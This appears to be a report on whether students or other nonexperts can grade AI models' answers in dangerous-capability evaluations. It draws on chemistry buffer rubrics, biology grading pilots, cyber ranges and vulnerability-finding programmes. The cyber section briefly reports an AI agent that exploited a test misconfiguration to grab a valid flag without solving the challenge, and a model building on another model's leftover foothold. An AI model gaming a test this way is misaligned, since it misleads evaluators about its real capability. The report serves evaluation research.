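| Set pH to 7.5 at the temperature of use | With hydrochloric acid | With sodium hydroxide |
| Top up with water | To 1 litre | To 1 litre |
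| Points if the grader matches words and numbers | 10 | 4 |
| Would it work? | No | Yes |

Every phrase in Answer 1 matches the rubric. But the hydrochloride is heavier than the base, so 6.06 grams gives a concentration of only 38 millimolar. The solution also starts at a pH of about 4.7, and adding acid moves it further from 7.5. Answer 2 uses the right mass of the hydrochloride and raises the pH with an alkali. With a pass mark of 5, a literal grader would pass Answer 1 and fail Answer 2, even though only Answer 2 works.

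The evaluator could add a line about the hydrochloride to the rubric, but only if they thought of it first. Exam boards handle such gaps by referral. AQA's *A-level Chemistry 7405/1 Paper 1 Inorganic and Physical Chemistry Mark scheme* (2025), for an exam that English pupils usually take at 18, requires examiners to refer answers that the scheme doesn't cover to the lead examiner. Student graders could do the same, but they would have to recognise which answers to refer. They would have little reason to refer either answer here, because Answer 2 looks wrong rather than unusual and nothing in Answer 1 looks out of place.

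### Additive and gated rubrics

In an additive rubric, each line earns its points regardless of the others, whereas in a gated rubric, an early error cancels later points. The choice affects how much a grader's mistake changes the score.

Most questions in the chemistry exam are additive. For example, one asks candidates to identify an element from the energy needed to remove its electrons one by one, and AQA has examiners mark the element and the two parts of the explanation independently. Examiners seem to mark such questions more consistently. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* describes a general finding that examiners' marks correlate more highly on structured questions, marked point by point, than on essays.

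Additive marking can still require subject knowledge. In one seven-mark question, candidates calculate how much the pH of a buffer changes when someone adds acid. They work out the starting amounts of the weak acid (0.00600 moles) and its salt (0.00800 moles), the amount of acid added (0.000300 moles), the new amounts, the hydrogen ion concentration, the pH, and finally the change, which is 0.03. A candidate who misplaces a decimal point and starts with 0.0600 moles of the weak acid, but makes no other mistake, gets 1.01. AQA deducts one mark for an arithmetic slip and expresses the later steps in terms of the earlier ones, so an examiner who follows the working gives 6 marks. A grader who only compares the candidate's numbers with the printed ones finds two matches and gives 2.

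AQA also has a rule against padding, which it sums up as "right + wrong = wrong". If a question asks for two answers for two marks, a candidate who gives two correct answers and one incorrect one gets one mark, and a candidate who gives two of each gets none. Under a plain additive rubric, a model could gain points by mentioning everything that might be relevant. AQA's rule doesn't penalize statements that are merely irrelevant, so the grader has to distinguish them from wrong ones, which requires knowledge that a student grader may lack.

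The accuracy rubric in OpenAI's 2024 uplift study was gated within each category. Gating suits a procedure because a fatal early error ruins everything that follows, but it also magnifies grading errors. If the buffer rubric were gated, so that the first failed line cancelled all later points, an answer with the wrong mass but no other errors would lose every point after the mass line. A grader who missed the wrong mass would mistakenly award all of those points.

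| Rubric | Professional's grade | Grade if a student misses the wrong mass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Gated | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Excessive strictness also lowers grades more with the gated rubric than with the additive one. If a grader wrongly fails each line of a perfect answer one time in ten, the average grade is 9 out of 10 with the additive rubric but 7.8 with the gated one (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.9³ + 2 × 0.9⁴).

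Gating also makes the rater gap depend on which line the mistake is in. Missing an error in the last line of the buffer rubric adds 2 points to the grade, while missing one in the first line adds 10, so no single correction would work for both. An evaluator who wants a gated rubric could have professionals grade the early lines and students grade the later ones.

### Three research assistants and 48 biology answers

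The most direct test of nonexpert graders is a small RAND pilot that Dev and colleagues published in April 2026. Its 48 questions and their rubrics came from *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The questions covered common laboratory techniques that someone could use to create stand-ins for biological threats. Each rubric had 1 to 22 items. The language model Mistral-7B wrote the answers, and three biologists with doctorates graded them.

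The three research assistants all had a degree, but not in biology. Their instructions were to enter 0 or 1 "for the presence of each item", with no partial points. They spent about five minutes on each answer and, like the biologists, had no training. Dev and colleagues say in one place that extra instructions discouraged the assistants from searching the web, but in another that the assistants were neither encouraged nor discouraged from using the internet or AI tools. Some of the grades may therefore reflect outside help.

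For comparison, three administrative assistants graded school essays from 1 to 6 for overall quality after practising on eight examples that showed the correct scores. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grades as a share of the scale.

| Grader | Material | Normalised error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | Biology answers | 0.187 | 0.156 to 0.222 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.086 to 0.163 |
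| Administrative assistants | School essays | 0.159 | 0.135 to 0.182 |
| GPT-4.1 | School essays | 0.134 | 0.117 to 0.150 |

An error of 0.187 is nearly two items on a ten-item rubric. That is a large error for graders who were only recording what was present, which should be the easiest of the four acts. The administrative assistants did slightly better on essays, but the intervals overlap and the two groups had different scales and training, so the difference is poor evidence that biology is harder for nonexperts to grade.

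Some of the research assistants' 0.187 error may come from disagreement among the biologists. If a rubric has a single item and two of the three biologists award the point, the reference grade is 0.67. A research assistant can only enter 0 or 1, so the smallest possible error is 0.33. Comparing each biologist with the average of the other two would show how much this matters, but Dev and colleagues don't report that comparison. The assistants would be nearly as good as a professional if a single biologist's error were 0.15, but far worse if it were 0.05.

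An evaluator also could not use the average error to correct the assistants' grades, because it does not show whether they were too generous or too harsh. It measures the error of assistants grading individually. Averaging their three grades would probably have brought the result closer to the biologists' grades, just as combining crowd workers' answers helped in Snow and colleagues' study, but only to the extent that the assistants made different mistakes.

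Another limitation is that the pilot used Mistral-7B, a small and now very weak model. A modern model might include nearly every item on the list. The assistants would then easily match the experts' grades, but those grades would no longer separate good protocols from bad ones. The evaluator would need a rubric that covers correctness and order, and the pilot provides little evidence about how well nonexperts would apply one. Persaud and colleagues list the sequence of steps among the challenges they still have to address in designing rubrics.

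In their text, Dev and colleagues make the research assistants look closer to GPT-4.1 than they were. They fitted regressions to 288 errors, 48 from each of the three assistants and 48 from each of three sets of GPT-4.1 scores. In the simplest version, the assistants' average error is 0.187 and GPT-4.1's is 0.053 lower, a statistically significant difference. But they emphasise a version with "grader fixed effects", which gives each grader a separate adjustment. In that version, GPT-4.1's advantage is only 0.015 and not significant, and they describe the intercept, 0.137, as the assistants' average error.

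It cannot be their average, which is 0.187. Once every grader has a separate adjustment, a general adjustment for being an autograder has nothing left to explain, because knowing which grader gave a score already settles whether it came from a machine. Many combinations of numbers then fit the data equally well, and the software has to choose one. If it drops a term, the intercept can become the error of one reference assistant. Some programs instead choose the combination whose squares have the smallest sum, and that rule reproduces the published figures:

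intercept = (0.122 + 3 × 0.187) / 5 = 0.137

autograder term = 0.122 − 0.137 = −0.015

Here 0.122 is the implied error of one set of GPT-4.1 scores. The 0.015 is therefore probably not a comparison with a single assistant, and it certainly isn't the gap between the two groups. The better estimate of that gap is 0.053. (The essay figures don't quite fit together either: the simple regression implies an average error of 0.132 for the administrative assistants, not 0.159.)

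The 0.053 figure describes only three people. Dev and colleagues calculate that a test of this size could reliably detect only a gap of 0.080 or more, and they call for larger samples. The pilot still makes it hard to argue that a good rubric turns any educated person into an expert grader, but it cannot show how much worse such a person grades than an individual biologist.

### School biology exams

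A larger test used answers from an international exam that pupils usually take at about 16. In *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, Suto and Nádas (2008) gave five groups of markers the same 50 answers to each of 23 biology questions and counted how often the marks matched the principal examiner's exactly. They report 42 markers, although the group sizes add up to 41.

Thirteen of the questions required only simple strategies, such as scanning for a letter or a number, and every group marked these almost perfectly. The other ten required more evaluation. Suto and Nádas give the overall agreement for each group. The last column is an estimate of agreement on the harder questions, calculated from the overall figure by assuming that the simple ones were marked perfectly, so the true figures are probably slightly higher.

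| Markers | Number | Agreement, all questions | Implied agreement, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 8 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Biology teachers | 9 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Biology graduates | 8 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Graduates in other subjects | 9 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| People without a degree | 7 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The examiners and the people without degrees differ by 7 percentage points overall and by about 16 on the harder questions. An evaluator who tested student graders on a mix of simple and difficult rubric lines could easily miss a gap like this.

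Biology graduates marked barely more accurately than other graduates. A marker's highest level of education in any subject predicted accuracy better than education in a relevant subject, and both predicted it better than teaching or marking experience. Suto and Nádas think this is most likely because good marking depends on following instructions and interpreting the mark scheme as its author intended. This is encouraging for evaluators who want to use general research staff.

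However, many graduates in other subjects will have studied the biology at school, whereas few will have studied what can go wrong in a specialised laboratory procedure. The markers also had much more preparation than RAND's assistants. They practised on five answers to each question and then marked ten more as a test, and anyone who fell short of the required accuracy marked another ten. The examiner's mark is also one person's judgement, and the experienced examiners may have matched it partly because they were used to marking in the same way.

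Students who grade each other's work have less reason to be strict. *An Analysis of Calibrated Peer Review (CPR) in a Science Lecture Classroom* (2008) compared scores from an online peer-review system with the instructor's scores in an introductory zoology class. The peer scores were significantly higher on two of three essays. Vetted students grading a model's answers would have no classmates to please, so they could well be less lenient. The result on the third essay is also a reason not to assume that a gap found on one assignment will appear on the next.

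### The missing test in chemistry

No published study seems to have given the same AI-written chemistry answers to students, or to other nonspecialists, and to professional chemists.

The closest evidence comes from science exams in England that cover biology, chemistry and physics in one paper, so examiners have to mark outside their own subject. *Who should mark our science exams?* (Pointer, 2014) compared examiners from the three subjects on answers that senior examiners had already marked, which AQA mixes into examiners' ordinary work to check its quality. It focused on the 125 hardest to mark. On an item of average difficulty among these, biologists had about a 93% chance of giving the correct mark, whichever science it covered. The results for chemists and physicists varied more, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

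*A Rasch analysis of the quality of marking of GCSE Science* (2013), Pointer's fuller report, calls the differences between specialisms "minor at worst". He thinks a clear mark scheme and trained markers probably matter most. That supports using a biologist to check simple chemistry against a good rubric. It doesn't support using untrained students, because all the markers were examiners who had chosen to mark a combined science paper. The chemistry was also at school level, where a biologist is hardly a layperson.

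Two classroom studies involve students closer to the right level, but neither settles the question. Davey and Palmer, in *Student Peer Assessment*, had third-year chemical engineering students mark each other's work, some with the lecturer's ideal solutions and some without. The average marks did not differ significantly. That might mean the students already knew enough to mark without the solutions, or that those without them marked some work too high and some too low, and the errors cancelled out. *A Comparison Between Student Peer Review and Instructor Review Effectiveness* compared student and instructor feedback on general chemistry laboratory reports, using the same rubric, to find out which improved the students' writing more. But this doesn't establish that students grade accurately, because a reviewer can help a writer without being an accurate grader.

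The biology results may not carry over to chemistry. Whether a chemical procedure works can depend on details that a grader has to consider together, such as the form of a reagent, its mass and the amount of acid. A reaction that stays cool in a small flask can also overheat in a large vessel, which loses heat more slowly for its volume. A student grader would get no warning of this from a rubric written for the small flask.

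In a first test, chemistry undergraduates and professional chemists could grade the same few dozen harmless protocols, which would require no hazardous material or background checks. The test should compare each chemist's grades with those of the other chemists as well as the students. The set should include answers like the two hydrochloride ones, which would separate the students who understand the method from those who are matching numbers.

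## Grading code, vulnerabilities and attacks

A computer can often check whether a cyberattack worked, which it can't do for a buffer protocol, so cyber evaluations need far fewer human graders than evaluations in biology or chemistry. People still have to interpret the successes, judge how close failed attacks came to working, and decide whether a flaw that a model reports is real and serious.

### When a machine can check the result

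The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. To solve it, a model had to recover one secret value belonging to an administrator account in the research part of the network (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). A program can check this value like any captured flag, and a model has practically no chance of guessing it.

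These runs were too long to grade by reading. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading that much would take about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Much of the total is probably earlier text that the model processed again, but reading even a tenth of it would take about nine weeks full-time.

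The check is more informative when a model succeeds than when it fails, because a correct value shows that the model could do the task under those conditions. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never recovered the value, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed the result.

Somebody also has to decide which runs count. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. Its success rate is 100% if the evaluator excludes that run and 92% if it counts as a failure. Excluding the run is reasonable as long as the model didn't cause the fault, and a person has to establish that.

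Human judgement can also enter before a test starts. The security company Irregular scores models against concrete objectives on real software and hardware, and sorts the challenges by difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Each success may be beyond dispute, but neither model's results follow the difficulty labels, which a reader might take at face value.

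### Success for the wrong reason

A configuration mistake in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models still had no login details, but they effectively started with an attacker's foothold in the network. The automatic check looked only at the final value, so it would have given the same result with or without the mistake. According to Thesis9, the institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version to distinguish breaking in from moving around once inside.

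Mistakes like this can make a test much easier than its designers think. SC Media describes a study in which an AI agent found a misconfiguration in the testing environment that exposed a database containing the flag. The agent submitted the flag, which was valid, without solving the challenge the researchers had set.

It isn't always obvious whether to throw out such a run. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by building on the progress that a different model had left behind in the target system. RAND treats this as a warning about real networks, where a company may only partly clean up after an attack, though it could also look like contamination between runs. Real networks contain configuration mistakes too, so a grader has to decide whether a shortcut is an artifact of the test or a realistic feature of the network it imitates.

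### How close a failed attack came

A pass-or-fail check gives a model that almost succeeded the same score as one that did nothing. The AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, was a simulated attack with 32 steps. The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that the average number of steps completed with a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8. None of the seven finished the range, so a pass-or-fail check would have scored them all zero and hidden the improvement.

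Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute reports that it completed 22 steps on average, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven failed attempts. How close that is to finishing depends on what the other 14 steps involve. If a single obstacle stopped most of the failed attempts, a slightly better model might finish every time.

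Counting the steps an agent completes requires a list of steps, which designers can write when they have planted a route through the network. The benchmark in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* takes its checkpoints from public write-ups of each challenge. A language model summarises the record of the run and judges which checkpoints the agent reached. Like a rubric for a laboratory procedure, this method may give little credit to an agent that finds a different route.

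Zero Energy had no planted route, so graders had no intended sequence of steps to check a run against. An evaluator could still record milestones, such as the model reaching a particular part of the network. But to judge whether a failed run was promising, someone would need to understand the model's approach and whether it could have worked.

Company thresholds raise similar questions. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. A machine can confirm that the attack worked, but whether the attack was novel and the target hardened is a matter of professional opinion.

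### Whether a reported flaw is real

Models also search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and people check the findings. Anthropic publishes running totals for its programme, which uses Claude models to search open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real.

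The reviewers reproduce the problem described in the model's report, decide whether it is a genuine bug, rate its severity, and write their own report for the software's maintainers. This process is slow. In May, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By November, the outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 candidates, even though they had more than tripled their output.

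The 94.2% may not apply to the unreviewed findings, because Anthropic prioritises reviewing those that look most serious. The figure also includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code rarely runs. These are real flaws, but they matter much less to an evaluator assessing how dangerous a model is.

A high rate of valid reports also makes it hard to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. A student who approved every report without reading it would have agreed with the firms 94.2% of the time, but with a Cohen's kappa of zero. The same student would do terribly on reports from the public. The security vendor Patrowl says that curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bug bounty programme after the share of valid reports fell below 5%. An evaluator testing student reviewers should therefore include many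 false reports, some of them convincing.

### How severe it is

Security professionals often rate a vulnerability's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rater answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as whether an attacker needs a login, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above are critical, and scores from 7 to 8.9 are high.

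The formula is exact, but the answers aren't always obvious. Under version 3.1, a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet with the worst possible effects scores 9.8 if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and 8.8 if the victim first has to open a file. Two raters who disagree only about that question would put the flaw in different bands.

Anthropic uses four bands and compares Claude's first rating with the one that the outside firm later gave. The table covers 1,868 findings.

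| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's ratings match the firms' exactly for 88.0% of the findings and are within one band for 97.9%. The second figure is weak evidence of agreement. The firms rated only 55 findings as low, so a rater who called every finding "high" would have been within one band 97.1% of the time. The exact matches are better evidence, because the same rater would have matched only 65% of the firms' ratings. Cohen's kappa for Claude and the firms is 0.78.

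Agreement is worst on critical ratings, where it matters most. The firms accepted only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. SecurityWeek reports that XBOW, a company that tested Mythos Preview, also found that it tends to overstate the practical relevance of its findings. But when Claude rated a finding medium and the firm disagreed, the firm's rating was higher in 35 cases and lower in 2, so moving all of Claude's ratings down a band would make them worse.

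These figures could overstate Claude's performance. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* states that the firm assigns its rating during its review, but not whether the reviewers could see Claude's rating and be influenced by it. The table also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws, so findings that the firms downgraded may be less likely to appear.

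An earlier result suggests that this selection might matter. According to TechRadar, outside researchers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical by May 2026. They confirmed 90% of them as valid but only 62.4% as high or critical, so about 69% of the valid findings were high or critical. In the November table, that share is 96%. The model or the process may have improved, but the two samples probably also differ in what they leave out.

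The table compares a model with a firm, so it can't show how often two professionals would agree. Anthropic does mention that maintainers often have severity rules specific to their own project, so one may rate as critical what another rates as low. It says the firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take this context into account. A student who had mastered the CVSS questions but knew nothing about the project would lack that context.

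### Students, freelancers and company developers

Security researchers have compared students with professionals, but mostly by asking them to write code. In *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina (2020) asked 40 computer science students, 43 freelancers and 36 company developers to complete the registration system for a social network, which involves storing users' passwords. Only some were explicitly told to store the passwords securely.

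Every student who wasn't given that instruction stored the passwords as readable text, which is about as insecure as possible. Some participants said they would have been more careful if they had been working for a real company. To test this, Naiakshina told the freelancers they were working for a start-up, but they still behaved much like the students. The company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either the students or the freelancers.

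The instruction had a significant effect in all three groups. Naiakshina concludes that students may be suitable when researchers want to know how to improve security, rather than which group performs best. This fits the earlier evidence that students are more useful for measuring effects than performance levels, although the size of the effect may have differed between groups.

Some of the students' failures came from not thinking about security until someone mentioned it. A rubric line such as "stores passwords securely" would at least make a student grader check how the code stores passwords. But some participants who had the security instruction still chose weak methods, so the rubric would also have to list which methods are acceptable.

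Another experiment, on active users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found no advantage for professionals. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) reports that neither being a professional nor having a security background correlated with how secure the participants' solutions were. Students who are active on GitHub may be keener programmers than the average student in a university laboratory, which could explain the difference from Naiakshina's company developers. Smith, Danilova and Naiakshina (2022), in *A Meta-Research Agenda for Recruitment and Study Design for Developer Studies*, still listed the use of students in place of company developers as an open question.

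Graders read code instead of writing it, and the two may not be interchangeable. In *Write, Read, or Fix?*, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024) had Python programmers do two encryption tasks by writing code from scratch, looking for problems in existing code, or fixing such problems. They tested whether reading or fixing could replace writing in security studies and found both less effective. A group's record at writing secure code is therefore uncertain evidence of how well it would spot flaws in other people's code. The inspection experiments described earlier are a better guide to that.

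### Screening out people who cannot program

The "professionals" in these studies are mostly software developers, who may know little about attacks. *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 706 people from six sources, including computer science students, freelancers, crowd workers and developers with apps in Google's store. The app developers averaged 11 years of professional experience and the students about 2. But the six groups did not differ significantly in years of security experience, and the highest group average was only 4.4 years. Replacing a student with an ordinary developer would therefore add a lot of programming experience but perhaps not much knowledge of security.

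These are also self-reports. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated themselves highest in most programming languages and areas of development, and 22% said they had specialised in computer security in their studies, compared with at most 4% in any other group. Exaggeration seems a more likely explanation than the site attracting unusually versatile security graduates. Kaur and colleagues warn of fraudulent responses there and recommend screening people first.

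Simple checks catch many people who exaggerate their programming experience. Danilova and colleagues, whose work Kaur and colleagues describe, developed short questions to test whether someone can program. On the crowd-work site Clickworker, 42% of users who advertised programming skills did not meet their criteria. Kaur and colleagues used two of the questions on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, another crowd-work site. They also removed 68 people who claimed developer experience in the screening survey and then contradicted themselves in the main one.

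Those questions protect less well now because anyone can paste them into a chatbot. An evaluator could ask them in a supervised session, which is easy to arrange for students but much harder for an online crowd. Passing would still show only that a person can program. The Mechanical Turk workers who gave those remarkable accounts of their security skills had passed two programming questions.

### Which judgements a student could make

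None of these studies had students grade a model's attack, so any division of the work has to rest on what each judgement requires.

| Judgement | A screened student could | A practitioner should |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attack succeed? | Confirm the result if the automatic check fails to run | Decide whether the goal represents a serious attack |
| Did a setup error help? | Compare the logs with a list of permitted systems | Decide whether the shortcut invalidates the run |
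| How close was a failure? | Count steps on a planted route | Assess a route that nobody planned |
| Is a reported flaw real? | Follow written instructions to reproduce it | Decide whether a harmless-looking bug matters, or why a reproduction failed |
| How severe is it? | Answer the factual CVSS questions | Settle the answers that depend on how people use the software |

Students need good instructions even for the tasks in their column. If a student can't reproduce a bug, the model may have invented it, or the student may have installed the wrong version of the software. Counting every failed reproduction as a false report would understate what the model can do. It is safer to let students confirm bugs but not reject them.

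Severity would be the easiest of these judgements to test. Once a finding's disclosure period ends, Anthropic can publish a record with the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. An evaluator could remove the ratings from findings that maintainers have patched, then ask students and practitioners to rate them independently. The sample should include many findings near the line between critical and high, where Claude and the firms disagreed most. The students would have to work offline because the firms' ratings are public.

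## How reliable the professional standard is

Studies of substitute graders usually treat professionals' grades as correct. But a student who disagrees with a professional on 20% of answers is a poor substitute if two professionals disagree on 2%, and a good one if they disagree on 25%. Professionals can also agree and be wrong, which is hardest to detect when they are judging whether a plan would work and nobody will ever try it.

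### Leaving out one expert at a time

Suppose three chemists and a student each grade three buffer protocols out of 10.

| Protocol | Chemist A | Chemist B | Chemist C | Chemists' average | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The student is always 2 points away from the chemists' average. Each chemist is 1.33 points away on average, so the student looks 50% worse. This comparison is unfair to the student because each chemist's own grade makes up a third of the average and pulls the average toward it.

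A fairer method leaves out one chemist at a time and compares that chemist's score with the average of the other two. On protocol 1, for example, Chemist A gave an 8 and the other two averaged 5, so the error is 3 points. Across all three chemists and all protocols, the average error is 2 points. The evaluator also compares the student with each pair of chemists. The student's average error is also 2 points, so the student is as close to the chemists as they are to each other.

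When a grader is compared with the panel average, including their own grade in that average shrinks their measured error by a third on a panel of three and by half on a panel of two. Leaving it out therefore matters most for the small panels that evaluators tend to use. RAND's pilot with research assistants did not compare each grader with the rest of the panel.

Disagreement among professionals also limits how well anyone else can match them. Suppose each chemist's grade is the protocol's true quality plus some independent noise, and any two chemists' grades have a correlation of r. A perfect grader, who always gave the true quality, would have a correlation with the average of n chemists of

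√(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r))

If r is 0.5 and there are two chemists, this is 0.82. A third chemist's correlation with the same average would be only 0.58. A student as noisy as a chemist can't be expected to do better than 0.58, but a less noisy grader can. Averaging reduces noise, which is how the averaged emotion ratings of Snow and colleagues' crowd could beat a single expert's.

Published comparisons don't always measure people and models against the same target. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to risks, had two experts judge each response separately and then settle their disagreements. Its human figures compare the experts' first judgements with each other, while its model figures compare each model with the final consensus. If two experts disagreed on 20 of 100 responses and each won half of the arguments, they would agree with each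 other 80% of the time, but each would agree with the consensus 90% of the time. A model that matched the consensus 85% of the time would look better than the experts if compared with the 80%, but worse if compared with the 90%. Even the 90% overstates the experts' reliability, because they wrote the consensus themselves. A third expert who took no part in the discussion would be a better comparison.

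### How often experts disagree

Agreement within the same expert panel can look high or low depending on the statistic. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), seven experts assessed 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer, with three experts per paper. At least two of the three gave the same answer in 310 of 336 multiple-choice cases (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34.

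Neither figure is easy to interpret. If three people choose at random from four options, at least two will match 62.5% of the time, and with two options they always will. Alpha can be low simply because most questions have the same answer, which raises the agreement expected by chance. The researchers decided that alpha did not reflect the broader pattern and designed their own measures.

They then tested whether language models behaved like experts by adding each model's answers to the experts' and checking whether agreement fell. Adding GPT-5 did not lower agreement significantly. This test is easier to pass than leaving one expert out, because three of the six pairs among four graders contain only experts. If experts match each other 70% of the time and a student matches them 50% of the time, adding the student lowers overall agreement to 60%, a drop of 10 points when the actual gap is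 20.

The study also had a trainee clinician-scientist answer the questions that needed research training but no specialist knowledge, such as describing a paper's sample. That seems a sensible way to save the experts' time. However, because only one person answered these questions, we can't tell how often a specialist would have disagreed.

In materials science, agreement depended heavily on which experts were included. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) asked eight researchers to grade 20 AI-written recipes for making materials. They reported agreement among all eight and among the three from the institution whose experts were most confident on average. The published figures are intraclass correlations for each panel's average grade, which tend to rise as the panel grows. The last two columns convert these correlations into the reliability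 of a single expert by dividing each figure A by k − (k − 1)A, where k is the number of experts.

| Criterion | Average of the three | Average of all eight | One of the three | One of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable raw materials | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Feasible procedure | 0.70 | −0.58 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Overall score | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that larger panels may agree better on straightforward criteria, such as the choice of raw materials. The converted figures show almost no difference on that criterion, so the larger panel's advantage seems to come from averaging more grades. The difference on feasibility is real and large. The eight experts' grades contained no consistent information about which procedures were more feasible.

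This is a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations because feasibility, which here meant whether someone could realistically carry out the procedure in a lab, is the criterion closest to what they try to measure. The three confident experts all came from the same institution and may have shared its habits, so using only their ratings might not give a more reliable standard. Nobody made the materials to check which experts were right.

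The choice of panel also changed which autograder looked best. The August version of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.80 with the three confident experts and 0.61 with all eight. The November version had correlations of 0.63 and 0.75. The choice of panel could also change which of two students an evaluator picks as a grader.

Evaluators can measure how much the choice of reference matters by keeping the grades fixed and changing the reference. *SoundnessBench* (2026) does this with research proposals, comparing the same model predictions first with labels based on conference peer reviews, then with experts' judgements of the proposals alone, and then with only the labels on which both sources agree. Evaluators could test student graders against two separate professional panels in the same way.

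Agreement is especially hard to measure when nearly all the answers are good. Kim and colleagues' eight experts also checked ten recipes that a model had extracted from published papers. The recipes averaged 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.26. Some experts ignored small discrepancies, such as a different name for a piece of equipment, while others deducted points for them. Because the recipes varied so little in quality, these differences in strictness had a large effect on the correlation. This problem will presumably become more common in dangerous-capability evaluations as models write better plans.

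### What it took to reach 77% agreement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. This first required reliable human judgements, which were difficult to get. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, the others shared that preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

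The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 comparisons. They estimate that another experienced researcher would match the label on 77% of them. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60%.

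The 77% comes from a form of leave-one-out comparison. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly drew a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. They then checked which proposal in each comparison scored higher. A more common method compares the label only with people who scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues report that this method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 comparisons.

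Both figures apply to comparisons that one researcher found easy. An evaluator who needs a grade for every plan can't discard the difficult ones, so the relevant ceiling may be much lower.

Discussion alone did not make the judgements more reliable. Across all levels of confidence, agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell from 53% to 49%. It rose only for strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, based on 76 and 65 comparisons respectively. An evaluator who has graders discuss their disagreements, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest, should check some of the results with a professional who didn't take part, since two people can persuade each other of the same mistake.

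The transcripts help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or better preparation could fix these mistakes. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which a stricter rubric might settle. The largest identified category, at 23%, was disagreement about facts that nobody had established yet and that only an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise.

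### Errors in the answer key

Professionals also make mistakes when they write reference answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked the questions, but they did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

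FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own agent, Crow, together with independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Published papers contain errors too, so the contradicted answers are doubtful but not necessarily wrong.

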